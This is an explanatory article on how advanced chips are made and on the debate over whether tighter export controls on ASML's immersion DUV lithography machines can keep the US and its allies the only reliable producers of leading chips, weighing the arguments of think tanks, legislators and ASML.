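# Can the United States and its allies remain the only reliable producers of the most advanced chips?

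## How advanced chips are made, and what exactly is being claimed

A computer chip is a small piece of silicon that carries transistors, the switches a computer uses to calculate and store data. An advanced chip has billions of them. The most powerful chips, including the processors that train and run artificial intelligence (AI), are made almost entirely in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States. The machines used to make them come mainly from the Netherlands, Japan and the United States. China also makes chips in very large numbers, but it trails in making the most advanced ones. Since 2019, the United States and its partners have refused to sell China some of the machines it would need to catch up.

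How much more they should refuse is disputed. Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argued in *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) that tighter controls would keep the United States and its allies "the only producers capable of reliably manufacturing the highest-performing chips on the market". That statement contains several claims, and separating them requires some knowledge of how chips are made.

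### From design to finished chip

Engineers first design the chip with software that lays out the transistors and checks the result. Three suppliers based in the United States (Cadence, Synopsys and Mentor Graphics, which the German firm Siemens owns) hold about 70 percent of the market for this software, according to *Taiwan at the Core* (2026), a book-length survey of the industry. Most companies that design chips own no factory. Among the ten largest, American firms took about 92 percent of revenue in 2025, and Nvidia, whose processors dominate AI, took 57 percent alone. Counting only the top ten overstates the American lead somewhat. Across all design firms in 2024, the American share was about 69 percent, with Taiwan at 17 and China at 12.

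The design then goes to a fabrication plant, or fab. There the raw material is a wafer, a thin disc of silicon on which the fab makes many chips side by side, building them up in layers. ASML's *Strategic report*, from the Dutch company that leads the world in lithography machines, lays out the cycle for one layer:

1. A deposition machine covers the wafer with a thin film of conducting, insulating or semiconducting material.
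2. Another machine coats the film with photoresist, a chemical that reacts to light.
3. A lithography machine projects the circuit pattern onto the photoresist.
4. Baking and developing fix the pattern.
5. An etching machine uses reactive gases to eat away the unprotected film.
6. Where the design calls for it, a beam of charged atoms tunes the electrical properties of the silicon.
7. The fab strips off the remaining photoresist and starts on the next layer.

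Making a modern "7 nm" processor involves more than 80 lithography steps, according to the American Enterprise Institute, and can take six months.

No country makes all the machines for this cycle. In the third quarter of 2025, American companies, chiefly Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, earned about 44 percent of the revenue of the ten largest equipment makers. They are strongest in deposition, etching and inspection. Dutch companies earned 28 percent of the revenue and Japanese companies 24 percent. Naura, the only Chinese company in the ten, earned a little over 4 percent. Four Japanese firms also supply roughly three quarters of the world's high-end photoresist, one of the chemicals used in the process, and almost all of the kind that the newest lithography machines require.

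Fabs belong either to companies that make their own designs, such as Intel, or to foundries, which manufacture for others. The Taiwanese foundry TSMC took a record 72.5 percent of world foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to figures from the research firm TrendForce in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). South Korea's Samsung had 5.9 percent and China's largest foundry, SMIC, had 5.4 percent, according to Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026). Foundry revenue includes older kinds of chips as well as advanced ones, so these similar shares don't mean that Samsung and SMIC have similar technology. SMIC's growth that quarter came from stockpiling by makers of PCs and other consumer goods, from supporting chips for AI servers and from flash memory, according to 蘇 (2026), in *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高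 市占72.5%稱王*. In the same quarter, TSMC earned its first revenue from a "2 nm" process, the most advanced on sale.

The last step is packaging. A saw cuts the wafer into individual chips, called dies, and a packaging plant encloses the working ones and adds the electrical connections to the rest of the device. This is routine work for most chips, and Chinese firms do a good deal of it. They earned 28.5 percent of the ten largest packaging contractors' revenue in 2024, compared with 54 percent for Taiwanese firms and 15 percent for the one American firm. AI processors are harder to package because they need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit right beside the processor and feed it data. Demand for TSMC's method of mounting the two together has exceeded supply since 2023.

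*Taiwan at the Core* reprints a Boston Consulting Group estimate of how the work was divided among regions in 2022. The rows for software, design and machines are based on company revenue and headquarters location, while the last two rows are based on plant capacity and location.

| Share of each stage, 2022 (%) | US | EU | Japan | South Korea | Taiwan | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design software and reusable designs | 68 | 25 | under 1 | under 1 | 3 | under 1 |
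| Design of logic chips (processors) | 65 | 9 | 4 | 3 | 11 | 5 |
| Design of memory chips | 25 | under 1 | 7 | 60 | 4 | 3 |
| Manufacturing machines | 47 | 18 | 25 | 3 | under 1 | 3 |
| Wafer fabrication | 10 | 8 | 17 | 17 | 18 | 24 |
| Packaging and testing | 3 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 28 | 30 |

China has the world's largest share of wafer fabrication capacity, but most of it makes older kinds of chips for products such as cars and appliances. China could therefore still be far behind in making the most advanced chips.

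The table also shows why "Western", the usual shorthand for the leading group, is a poor name. The design offices are largely American and the lithography machines largely Dutch, but the most important factories are in East Asia. In the first quarter of 2026, buyers in Taiwan and South Korea spent $17.7 billion on chipmaking equipment, buyers in North America $3.3 billion and buyers in Europe less than $1 billion. ASML said it had sold "absolutely nothing" in Europe, its home continent, in 2026, according to Shilov (2026), in *ASML says it sold 'absolutely nothing' in Europe in 2026*. "The United States and its allies" is more accurate if "allies" means the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, though Taiwan has no formal defence treaty with Washington.

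### Dry DUV, immersion DUV and EUV

Governments argue more about lithography machines than about any other machines in a fab. A lithography machine works rather like a slide projector that shrinks the picture. Light passes through, or bounces off, a master copy of the pattern, and lenses or mirrors focus a reduced image onto the wafer. Light with a shorter wavelength can draw finer lines.

Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines are the older generation. The best of them use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres (nm), or millionths of a millimetre. A "dry" DUV machine has only air between the lens and the wafer, while an immersion DUV machine has a thin layer of water there, which lets the lens focus the same light more tightly and print finer patterns.

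Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm. To produce it, a laser vaporises 50,000 droplets of tin every second. Almost every known material absorbs this light, so the machines use mirrors instead of lenses. An EUV machine costs between $150 million and $400 million. An advanced immersion machine costs about $82.5 million on average, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nikon weaponizes lower prices to break ASML's lithography monopoly*.

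Even on a "3 nm" chip, the older immersion machines still carry out most of the patterning steps, while EUV handles the few layers with the finest detail, so TSMC needs both. A fab without EUV can still attempt those layers by exposing them several times on an immersion machine (multi-patterning), but this takes longer and spoils more chips. That is why legislatures now concern themselves with immersion machines, which two generations of executives have regarded as ordinary equipment.

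ASML is the only company that makes EUV machines, and it ships about 90 percent of immersion machines. In 2025 it shipped 48 EUV machines and 131 immersion machines. In its results for the second quarter of 2026, ASML (2026) put its capacity for that year at around 65 standard EUV machines and 130 immersion machines, and planned to increase each by 30 percent for 2027.

Nikon of Japan, which gave up on EUV in 2008, is the only other supplier of immersion machines outside China. *Nikon aims to challenge ASML's dominance in ArF immersion* (van Gerven, 2025) reported that Nikon sold 11 immersion machines in the year to March 2024 and none in the following nine months. The company is now offering lower prices and plans a new model for its 2028 fiscal year. For now, limiting who may buy immersion machines mainly means limiting the sales of one Dutch company, ASML, though Japan would have to agree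 to keep Nikon from picking up the lost business.

### Node names and yield

Chipmakers call each generation of their process a node and give it a name such as "7 nm", "5 nm" or "2 nm". The number was once close to the length of a part of the transistor, but it has long been a label that companies lower with each generation, whether or not anything on the chip has shrunk in proportion. On a "5 nm" chip, the spacing between neighbouring wires is some tens of nanometres. The critical dimension, unlike the node name, is a physical length, that of the smallest structure a machine can print.

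A lower node number reliably means a better process within one company's series, but it is only a rough guide when comparing companies. If SMIC announces a "5 nm" chip, no one can tell from the name alone how many transistors fit into a square millimetre, how much power they draw, or whether the company can make the chip at a profit. What counts as "leading edge" also changes over time, because the term means the most advanced node in volume production anywhere at the time.

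Profit depends heavily on yield, the share of dies on a wafer that work. Suppose two fabs each process a wafer that holds 60 large AI dies. The first has a yield of 80 percent and gets 48 working chips, while the second has a yield of 20 percent and gets 12. If the wafers cost the same to process, each working chip from the second fab costs four times as much.

The low figure in that example is plausible. The American Enterprise Institute paper cites estimates that SMIC's 5 nm process, which uses only immersion machines, has yields as low as 20 percent and costs 40 to 50 percent more than TSMC's equivalent. The paper does not specify whether the extra cost is per wafer or per working chip. If it is per wafer, the difference per working chip must be well over 50 percent.

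### Four claims in one sentence

"The only producers capable of reliably manufacturing the highest-performing chips" can mean any of the following:

1. Only the United States and its allies can make the best single chip.
2. Only they can make near-best chips at a good yield and a tolerable cost.
3. They make most of the world's AI computing power.
4. Only they can build the machines.

The allies can keep their monopoly on chipmaking machines and still lose their monopoly on advanced chips if they export the machines. In 2022 the Chinese company SMIC produced and sold 7 nm chips using imported equipment, without a single EUV machine. The allies still controlled the hardest machines to make and still led in the best single chip, but SMIC's chips were not far below the best, and the only remaining argument was about what they cost.

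Suppose each chip from the invented high-yield fab also does three times the work of a chip from the low-yield one. A wafer then gives 144 units of computing from the better fab (48 chips at 3 units each) and 12 from the worse. A government willing to pay for twelve times as many wafers would match its rival's total computing power while remaining behind on the best chip, yield and cost. Huawei, the Chinese technology company that is SMIC's main customer for such chips, already does something like this within a single product. Its CloudMatrix 384 server joins 384 Huawei processors to compete with an Nvidia system that has 72, each more powerful.

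China as a whole, though, is nowhere near that point. *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, a briefing from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), puts China's output of AI chips in 2026 at 1 to 2 percent of what American companies produce. This comparison counts Nvidia's chips as American, although TSMC manufactures them, mostly in Taiwan. The American Enterprise Institute publication also gives 1 to 2 percent, but as a share of the whole US-led industry's capacity. Both publications favour the export controls.

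The claim about machines is false if it means every machine in the fab. The Chinese company Naura sells a range of them, and IAPS accepts that China has matched foreign capabilities in simpler work such as packaging and testing. The claim is much stronger for lithography. China's purchases give some idea of its dependence on foreign equipment. It bought 30 percent of the world's chipmaking equipment in the first quarter of 2026, while its own manufacturers' share of sales was in single figures.

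The word "reliably" has two senses. An engineer would take it to mean that a process gives good yields month after month. A government may care more about whether chips would keep arriving through a blockade or an earthquake, and by that standard a lead that depends on fabs in Taiwan looks less secure.

### Why governments care

The main reason is AI. More computing power lets a developer train better models and run them for more users. The same models have commercial and military uses, including software engineering and cyber warfare. For AI, the total amount of computing power matters more than the quality of any one chip, and cost matters because developers need so many chips. A weapons programme, by contrast, might need only thousands of good processors, and a state could accept a very low yield to get them. Controls that hold back China's AI industry could therefore have little effect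 on its missiles.

Bargaining power is a separate motive, and it depends mostly on the chipmaking machines. *The Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Khan 2021) examines the industry component by component to find where the United States and its allies have the most leverage, with the aim of keeping it. The American Enterprise Institute paper likewise warns that cheap and plentiful Huawei chips would weaken Washington's influence over where other countries get their AI infrastructure. But China has leverage too. In 2025 it restricted exports of rare earth elements, which are used in the magnets of ASML's lithography machines, then suspended the restrictions for a year as part of a trade agreement with the United States.

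## The case for denying China immersion DUV machines

Almost two years before Washington imposed broad controls on chipmaking machines, Khan (2021), in *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, made the argument that most supporters of tighter controls still use. He looked for "chokepoints", inputs that China needs to make advanced chips and that only the United States and its allies currently sell. China was spending about $15 billion a year to subsidize its chip industry, mostly fabs and chip designers, and the fabs spent much of the money on foreign machines. If the allies refused to sell the machines, China would have to keep importing its best chips. The allies could then deny chips to the Chinese army and surveillance agencies while selling to everyone else.

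Khan wanted governments to refuse licences by default for both EUV and immersion DUV machines bound for Chinese fabs. Lithography suits this purpose because each kind of machine serves a particular range of nodes. A fab that cannot get the lithography machine for a node has little use for the etching and deposition machines that go with it, so one ban can stop a whole production line. Khan compared four places to draw the line:

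| Deny machines for chips at | What this mainly catches | Cost of the best chips China could still make, against 5 nm chips | Khan's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 nm and below | Immersion DUV | 25 times | Moderately effective in the near term |
| 28 nm and below | Immersion DUV, which this node requires | 13 times | Highly effective in at least the near term |
| 16 nm and below | Tools for newer transistor structures | 5 times | Highly effective in the medium or long term |
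| 5 nm and below | EUV | Under 2 times | Highly effective in the long term, but perhaps with little effect on China's capacity |

Khan made weaker claims about how long a stricter ban would work. He thought that China would need at least a decade to build commercial EUV machines and might never manage it, but that losing EUV alone would not hurt it very much. Losing immersion machines would hurt it a great deal, but Chinese firms were already trying to build their own. The Dutch government blocked EUV sales to China in 2019 and restricted sales of ASML's newest immersion machines in late 2023. Most Chinese buyers can still order an older immersion model, the NXT:1980i.

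Khan wanted the allies to keep selling advanced chips to China for civilian use, partly because a government that can buy good chips abroad may decide that copying every machine is not worth the money. This part of his plan has largely dropped out of the later debate. Senator Andy Kim, who introduced the MATCH Act with Senator Pete Ricketts, wants to control chips and machines together, according to his office's release, *Senators Kim and Ricketts Introduce MATCH Act* (2026). If China can buy neither, it has more reason to pay whatever its own machines cost.

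### The argument in six steps

Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres, in their American Enterprise Institute paper, apply Khan's reasoning to the immersion machines that China can still buy. Their claim that the United States and its allies can remain the only reliable producers of the best chips depends on controlling these. With the steps that other supporters fill in, the argument runs:

1. Advanced chips give a country a strategic advantage, above all in AI.
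2. Of all the things China needs to make such chips, the machines are the hardest to replace.
3. Denying China EUV machines has held back its chipmaking.
4. Immersion DUV machines are its main remaining route to advanced chips.
5. Ending sales of those machines, and servicing of the ones already in China, would close the route.
6. The lead or delay that this buys is worth the cost.

The case raises several empirical questions: how hard the machines are to copy, what the EUV ban achieved, what immersion machines can make, and what a cut-off would do. The value of the chips is mostly an empirical question too. Whether the result is worth the cost is partly a judgement about how much risk to accept and who should pay, so people who agree on all the facts could still disagree about it.

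In *Protecting the Foundation*, his testimony to a House subcommittee, McGuire (2025) makes the fullest case that the machines are hard to copy. Chris McGuire, who worked on export controls at the White House and the State Department, calls controls on the machines America's "single most decisive leverage point" in its technological competition with China. Washington can ration chips only as long as China can't make them itself. McGuire calls these machines "literally the hardest thing in the world for China to copy", though China has been very good at copying and scaling up other technologies, such as solar panels and batteries. He estimated that a fab with only Chinese equipment could probably reach no further than 90 nm, a node that dates from 2004.

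Some of the best evidence for this concerns EUV. ASML needed €6 billion and 17 years of research to make EUV a commercial product, as IAPS points out. But a ban on immersion machines works only while China cannot build its own, and they are easier to build than EUV machines. McGuire replies that they are still extraordinary machines, in which a lens flaw the size of a bacterium would destroy the image. SMIC is already testing an immersion machine from a Chinese start-up, Yuliangsheng, but such tools take years to become commercially useful, according to *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

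The EUV ban has held. *In the Chip War, Export Bans Have Worked* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026) reports that ASML has shipped no EUV machines to China since 2019. The ban's effect is harder to measure. McGuire puts China two generations behind the leading chipmakers in 2019 and three in 2025, and concludes that controls widened the gap. But Khan had already counted three generations in January 2021, when SMIC was making a few 14 nm chips and the leaders had reached 5 nm. By that count, the gap widened early and has since stayed about the same, while SMIC moved on to 7 nm. Keeping the gap the same is still a success if China would otherwise have caught up, but nobody can observe what China would have done without the ban.

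According to McGuire, the best Chinese AI chip in late 2025 had about 20 percent of the processing power of the best American one, and the companies' own plans imply that this will fall to 4 percent by the end of 2027. Supporters of denial still worry about immersion machines because China can make up for some of the difference by using more chips. CNAS notes that using many weaker chips takes more electricity, but that this is less of a problem for a country adding new energy sources so quickly. Khan assumed that 5 nm chips require EUV, but SMIC is now developing a 5 nm process without it. Fedasiuk and Torres wrote in July 2026 that Huawei was "on the cusp of producing advanced AI chips by the millions".

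### Three controls

Present controls depend heavily on what a buyer says it will make and whether it is on a list. The American Enterprise Institute proposals would instead have regulators set limits on measurable properties of the machine, including its wavelength, the aperture of its lens and its overlay accuracy. Overlay accuracy is how precisely one exposure lines up with another, and it matters because a small misalignment can ruin a layer made by multi-patterning.

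The plan would leave less capable DUV machines on sale, but it would affect more than advanced chips. Ball (2025), of the Foundation for American Innovation, told Congress that immersion machines can make both 28 nm chips, which are legal to produce for ordinary uses, and 7 nm chips, which fall under American controls. A limit strict enough to stop new 7 nm lines would therefore also stop many new 28 nm lines.

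Fedasiuk and Torres illustrate this double use with a tool designed for 28 nm that SMIC has been testing for 7 nm. But that tool appears to be Yuliangsheng's Chinese-built machine, which limits on ASML's exports could not have kept out. ASML's NXT:1980i is a better example. Chinese orders for it nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024, purportedly for fabs that make older chips, according to an October 2025 investigation by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party.

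China might also buy the restricted parts separately through other countries and assemble the machine at home. Fedasiuk and Torres accept that this could happen, but answer that assembling a lithography machine is far harder than buying one and that regulators can add controls on vital parts later.

Their next proposal is a countrywide presumption of denial, under which officials would refuse to license a machine for anywhere in China unless the applicant persuaded them otherwise. Khan had asked for this presumption in 2021 because American officials usually approved applications, and the House committee found much the same. In December 2020 the United States put SMIC on the Entity List, its list of restricted buyers, but adopted a permissive licensing policy for it. Over the next four years one toolmaker filed 196 applications to supply SMIC or its restricted affiliates. Officials approved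 110 and denied 22, though the approvals were very probably not for the most advanced equipment.

A countrywide ban also removes the advantage of buying through an unlisted company, as Huawei has done through its affiliates. The ban on EUV machines, which IAPS considers the most effective kind of control so far, applies to every buyer in China. Because the lithography machines are Dutch and Japanese, Fedasiuk and Torres would first seek a binding agreement with those governments. If that failed, they would use the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends American controls to foreign goods made with American technology. ASML's light sources, for example, come from Cymer in California.

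The three proposals depend heavily on the last one, a ban on servicing. By the paper's estimate, the machines already in China can print all the dies Huawei wants in 2026, so ending new sales would not stop that production. These machines need specialist maintenance about every six months, and ASML often provides it.

Supporters disagree about how quickly the machines would fail without that help. Khan thought in 2021 that they could take years to fall into disrepair. CNAS expects the fleet to degrade significantly in a year, and ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* mentions experts who think every tool would be inoperable by then. If Khan's guess was closer, a servicing ban would reduce China's output only gradually.

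McGuire and the House committee would go beyond lithography machines and ban sales to China of all equipment that can handle 300-millimetre wafers, the size used in advanced fabs and many older ones. This would also slow China's production of ordinary chips, which both want. The committee also argues that when the allies deny only a few kinds of machine, Chinese toolmakers can concentrate on replacing those while fabs import the rest. A general ban would force toolmakers to replace every kind at once, with fewer working fabs in which to test their machines.

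### Who bears the cost

The MATCH Act could put up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). Supporters acknowledge that there are drawbacks. Fedasiuk and Torres expect "deep diplomatic friction with the Netherlands" and probable Chinese retaliation. CNAS acknowledges that allied toolmakers would lose sales while American chipmakers and AI companies would gain from weaker Chinese competition.

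Their main answer is that most of the lost sales would reappear elsewhere. Khan argued that world demand for chips does not depend much on where the fabs are, so companies that do not build them in China will build them in other countries and buy the same machines. The House committee quotes two industry leaders who agreed. Peter Wennink, then chief executive of ASML, said that if China were excluded from growth, the fabs "would be built somewhere else", perhaps after "a temporary hiccup". Rick Wallace, chief executive of KLA, said of customers moving their investment that "it doesn't matter that much".

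This argument is most convincing for chips that foreign companies could still sell to China. If Washington also bans advanced AI chip sales there, Chinese demand for them gives nobody a reason to build a fab elsewhere. Khan also accepted that Chinese subsidies led to extra purchases of machines, which would disappear with the subsidies. Other buyers may make up the difference. CNAS (2026) calls the lost revenue "real but manageable" because demand for AI chips is growing so fast. ASML's plan to raise its capacity for immersion machines by 30 percent for 2027 also suggests that other buyers could replace the lost sales, unless the company is counting on Chinese orders to fill that capacity.

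The House committee adds that ASML and its peers are giving up only temporary revenue, because they will lose these customers anyway once SiCarrier, a Chinese toolmaker that wants to replace their equipment, has good enough machines. An investment company owned by the city of Shenzhen controls both SiCarrier and several fabs that buy foreign equipment.

Khan proposed compensating firms for losses in the meantime with research funding equal to their lost gross margin. A company that loses an $80 million sale but avoids $40 million in direct production costs would receive $40 million. He thought this might also persuade allied governments to join. The MATCH Act's sponsors put more weight on fairness to American firms, which already face stricter rules. In 2024 the three big American toolmakers sold $786 million of equipment to Chinese companies then under US restrictions, while ASML alone sold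 $2.98 billion.

### A permanent monopoly or a few years' delay

Supporters of the same controls hope for different results, and some want a lead with no end date. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said in 2022 that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in chipmaking. Khan, who has since worked for the National Security Council, endorsed the MATCH Act as a way to give America "an enduring lead". Representative Michael Baumgartner, who introduced the House bill, spoke of security "for the long haul" in a statement from Congresswoman Maggie Goodlander's office, *Goodlander Helps Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*. The claim that the allies can "remain" the only reliable producers also describes a lead with no end date.

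Others see controls as a way to gain time. FDD (2025), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, says that good controls "delay and degrade" China's ability to train and use the best AI, and "need not be perfect to be powerful". It recommends that the United States use the time to expand allied supply, tighten enforcement and spread American AI abroad before China can spread its own. CNAS expects further restrictions to slow China's efforts to make its own machines, but not to change its aim. The House committee predicts that a broad ban would halt Chinese production of advanced chips, yet it describes the benefit as "the necessary time" for America to invest in its own factories and strengthen its lead.

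The supporters' own forecasts suggest that a ban would delay China rather than hold it back permanently. Khan's table listed high effectiveness "in at least the near term" for a ban that included immersion machines. McGuire cites an estimate by ASML's chief executive that China will need 10 to 15 years to match the company's most advanced machines. That is a long time in AI, but China's dependence might end by then.

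The two aims also call for different tests. Suppose, using invented dates, that China would have good immersion machines of its own in 2034 if it could keep buying ASML's, but in 2031 if it could not, because the ban made it try harder. The ban would reduce China's chip output until 2031 and then leave the allies with a competitor three years early. That would be a failure for anyone who wants a permanent monopoly, but someone who thinks the next five years of AI matter most could still consider the ban worthwhile, provided that it cut China's output during those years and the United States and its allies made use of the time.

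## The case for continuing to sell them, and the case that the lead will end anyway

ASML's main argument against a ban is that it could make China try harder. The company accepts that China should not have EUV machines, but it wants to keep selling and servicing older machines there. Other critics doubt that any policy on machines, strict or lenient, can preserve the lead for long. They often appear to be on ASML's side because both are sceptical of tighter controls, but ASML thinks the lead can last if the allies manage it well.

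### ASML's argument: keep the customer

In October 2026, ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, told reporters that the MATCH Act would speed up China's development of competing machines (Zhang, 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*). That same month, its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said that Chinese lithography makers were no threat because they had made little progress and lacked motivation (财新网, 2026, *光刻机巨头ASML三季度营收创新高 开始接洽2030年订单*). These statements seem to conflict, because if Chinese makers are that weak, it is not obvious why speeding them up would be a concern.

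The statements are consistent if Chinese toolmakers lack motivation because their customers can still buy from ASML. A new lithography machine improves mostly by running in a busy fab, where engineers find its faults and report them to the maker. A fab manager who can order a proven ASML machine has little reason to risk expensive wafers on a Chinese one, so the Chinese maker wins few orders and learns slowly. A ban would take away the better machine and make every fab in China a potential customer for domestic ones.

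Fouquet says ASML has held close to 100 percent of the Chinese market for almost 30 years, according to 凤凰网's *阿斯麦CEO耍心机* (2026). He wants export controls to protect the most advanced technology without making a country so hopeless that it doubles or triples its own efforts. In May 2026 he compared a cut-off to leaving someone in a desert without food and asking how soon they would plant a garden, Global Times reported. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* that the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, also thinks restricting ASML too much would speed up Chinese innovation. His government separately objects on grounds of sovereignty and calls the bill's reach unacceptable between partners.

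ASML proposes to preserve a gap between generations of machines. The machines it sells to China are more than ten years behind the frontier, Fouquet says in 凤凰网's *ASML CEO富凯：我们注重商业信誉！* (2026). He has compared this to Nvidia's practice of selling chips from a few generations back. In an interview that AIChief republished, he described that practice as a way to do business and still keep a technological advantage. Sales to China also help pay for the research behind the next machines.

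The same reasoning applies to repairs. At a November 2026 forum attended by US under secretary of state Jacob Helberg, Fouquet argued that ASML's machines in China would keep running if its engineers left, because other technicians would soon take over, according to 凤凰网's *ASML CEO当众泼冷水* (2026). ASML would then know less about how the machines were running, and Chinese fabs would keep their new maintenance skills even if Washington later let ASML's engineers return. The allies would also no longer be able to threaten to withdraw servicing.

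ASML mainly rejects step 5 of the case for denial, that ending sales and servicing would close China's route to advanced chips. It therefore also rejects step 6, because a ban that built up a competitor would not be worth its cost. ASML accepts step 2, that the machines are the hardest thing to replace, but thinks this will stay true only as long as few people in China badly need a replacement.

ASML has a large commercial interest in continuing to sell to China. China was its biggest market in 2025, with 33 percent of its revenue, and the company expects about 20 percent in 2026. Servicing brings in steadier money than new machines do. ASML also benefits from telling investors that its Chinese rivals are weak and telling legislators that a ban would make them strong. Fouquet's criticism of the security case has softened. In September 2024 he called the curbs increasingly "economically motivated"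 (van Gerven, 2024, *ASML CEO calls out US export curbs as “economically motivated”*). Two years later he told the *Financial Times* that some limits reflected obvious and legitimate concerns (俄罗斯卫星通讯社, 2026, *阿斯麦公司总裁：对技术出口施加过度限制将使中国更加强大*). ASML could still be right, and few outsiders know as much about how Chinese fabs choose and use their machines.

The argument that losing Chinese sales would hurt ASML's research looks weak at present. ASML made a profit of €5.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than double the figure a year earlier, and it has begun discussing orders for 2030. It could probably afford to lose some Chinese sales without cutting research. That might change if the AI boom ended while a ban was still in force.

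### What supporters of denial say to ASML

SMIC's 7 nm chips show that a ten-year gap between machines does not guarantee a ten-year gap between chips. The comparison with Nvidia is also flawed, because an old lithography machine can keep printing new chips for years, while an old Nvidia chip provides only a fixed amount of computing power.

Supporters also doubt that China still needs a ban to motivate it. The government began its largest effort to build a domestic chip industry in 2014, five years before the Netherlands blocked EUV sales. It can also make chipmakers buy Chinese tools. In late 2025, officials began telling chipmakers, apparently without putting it in writing, that about half the tools in new production lines should be Chinese. They typically rejected plans that fell short, according to Triolo (2026), in *Innovation under Pressure*. If fabs have to buy Chinese tools, sales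 of foreign machines do not deprive Chinese toolmakers of orders.

But the officials made exceptions that leave much of ASML's argument intact. They applied the target mainly to older nodes and were flexible about advanced production, where there may not be enough good Chinese tools. That shortage is clearest in lithography, so this is also where Chinese fabs' preference for foreign machines still holds back a domestic rival most, and a ban would remove that preference.

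Continued sales also give Chinese engineers a source of parts and ideas, a drawback that ASML's executives tend not to mention. Triolo describes Chinese engineers working on an EUV prototype with parts from other ASML tools. An EUV machine needs new mirrors and a new light source, but engineers can reuse much else from a DUV machine, including the systems that handle wafers, damp vibration and control temperature. If the allies stopped selling DUV machines, Chinese engineers would have fewer to take apart, though they already have a large stock.

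Finally, supporters can do as McGuire does and cite Fouquet's estimate that China needs 10 to 15 years to catch up against ASML, his own company. ASML's argument depends on China being held back mostly by a lack of motivation, at least for immersion machines. If China mostly lacks skill, extra motivation will not help it catch up quickly.

### Why other critics expect the lead to end

The allies could enforce their export controls perfectly and still lose their monopoly if China has the means to make the most advanced chips itself. China has the money. *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, puts public funding for China's chip industry since 2014 at about $150 billion. The main American subsidy law, the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, authorised $52.7 billion.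 In late 2025 Beijing launched a venture fund that could eventually raise up to a trillion yuan ($144 billion) for technologies that include chips and AI. An official said the fund would invest over 15 to 20 years, so it could keep investing through a few years of setbacks caused by the controls.

China also has the engineers. Paul Triolo, a technology analyst at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, describes a network of roughly 2,000 companies around Huawei, along with about 30 organisations that work on advanced lithography. Some of the engineers used to work for ASML. These companies sell in China, where chipmakers are still building fabs, and Fouquet expects that construction to support demand for machines in 2027 and beyond.

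As for political will, President Xi Jinping has said that core technology "cannot be begged for". The most widely repeated Chinese target is 70 percent self-sufficiency in chips by 2028, which Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, supposedly told Xi in February 2025 that China would reach. The figure comes from an unofficial summary that circulated online after their meeting. The Communist Party's newspaper reported only that Ren was less worried than before about a shortage of chips and operating systems.

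Xiang Ligang, who heads a technology industry alliance in Beijing, expects Chinese lithography machines to become gradually more competitive between 2028 and 2030. Wei Shaojun of Tsinghua University is enthusiastic about SiCarrier but warns against concentrating on research and neglecting the rest of the supply chain. His warning is sound, because a lithography machine is of little use without the right chemicals, masks and inspection tools. Chinese officials and commentators also have a reason to sound confident, since Washington is more likely to drop its controls if it believes they are futile.

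Those who expect the lead to end do not think step 2 will stay true. The machines may be the hardest thing to replace today, but replacing them is not impossible. They also reject step 6, because they expect China to end up with its own machines and the allies to lose their Chinese customers. Triolo gives the example of CXMT, a Chinese memory maker that planned to raise about $4.2 billion by selling shares and to spend none of it on American tools, which it could no longer buy.

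Triolo goes further and disputes step 3, the claim that controls have held China back. He writes that the strategy of controlling chokepoints has "failed". CSIS analysts are more cautious. They accept that the controls limited China's ability to produce chips more advanced than 7 nm and slowed its use of AI in the short run, but they think the advantage may not last.

### Would it have ended without the controls?

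The record before 2022 does not strongly support one reading of "the lead will end anyway", that China was always going to catch up. China aimed to supply 70 percent of its own chips by the end of 2025, but according to CSIS it reached only about 30 percent. Despite years of subsidies, Chinese toolmakers held about 10 to 15 percent of their home market before the allies tightened controls. China already had the money and political will, but customers preferred foreign products.

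Triolo partly agrees with this. He rejects the idea that China always pursued self-reliance in chips aggressively, and he thinks that without American controls its fabs would have remained reluctant to use inferior domestic tools. He concludes that relaxing the controls on machines is the only way left for Washington to slow Chinese toolmakers, which is close to ASML's advice. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the lead is bound to end, because slowing the toolmakers could still change the outcome.

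A better version of the argument is that the controls started an irreversible change. Chinese fabs have learned that Washington can cut them off at short notice, so they may keep a domestic supplier even if the rules loosen. China's response to American AI chips offers some support for this. CSIS reports that when the Trump administration allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 AI processor to China, the Chinese government encouraged companies to avoid American chips unless absolutely necessary. This is a problem for ASML too, since it suggests that China may refuse foreign technology to avoid remaining dependent on it. But China had domestic AI chips to fall back on, and it has no equally good substitute for an ASML machine.

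Supporters of denial mostly answer with forecasts of when Chinese machines will arrive. In *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, Low, Turner and Dean (2026) use ASML's history as a guide and expect commercial-scale Chinese immersion machines in the mid-2030s and EUV machines in the late 2030s. They point out that ASML relies on 5,100 suppliers and that one EUV machine has more than 100,000 components. Triolo thinks mass production of Chinese immersion machines could begin in the second half of 2027, if the machines prove reliable enough. The two forecasts for immersion machines are some eight years apart, though part of the gap may be due to different definitions, because a first production run can come well before a machine that fabs would choose freely.

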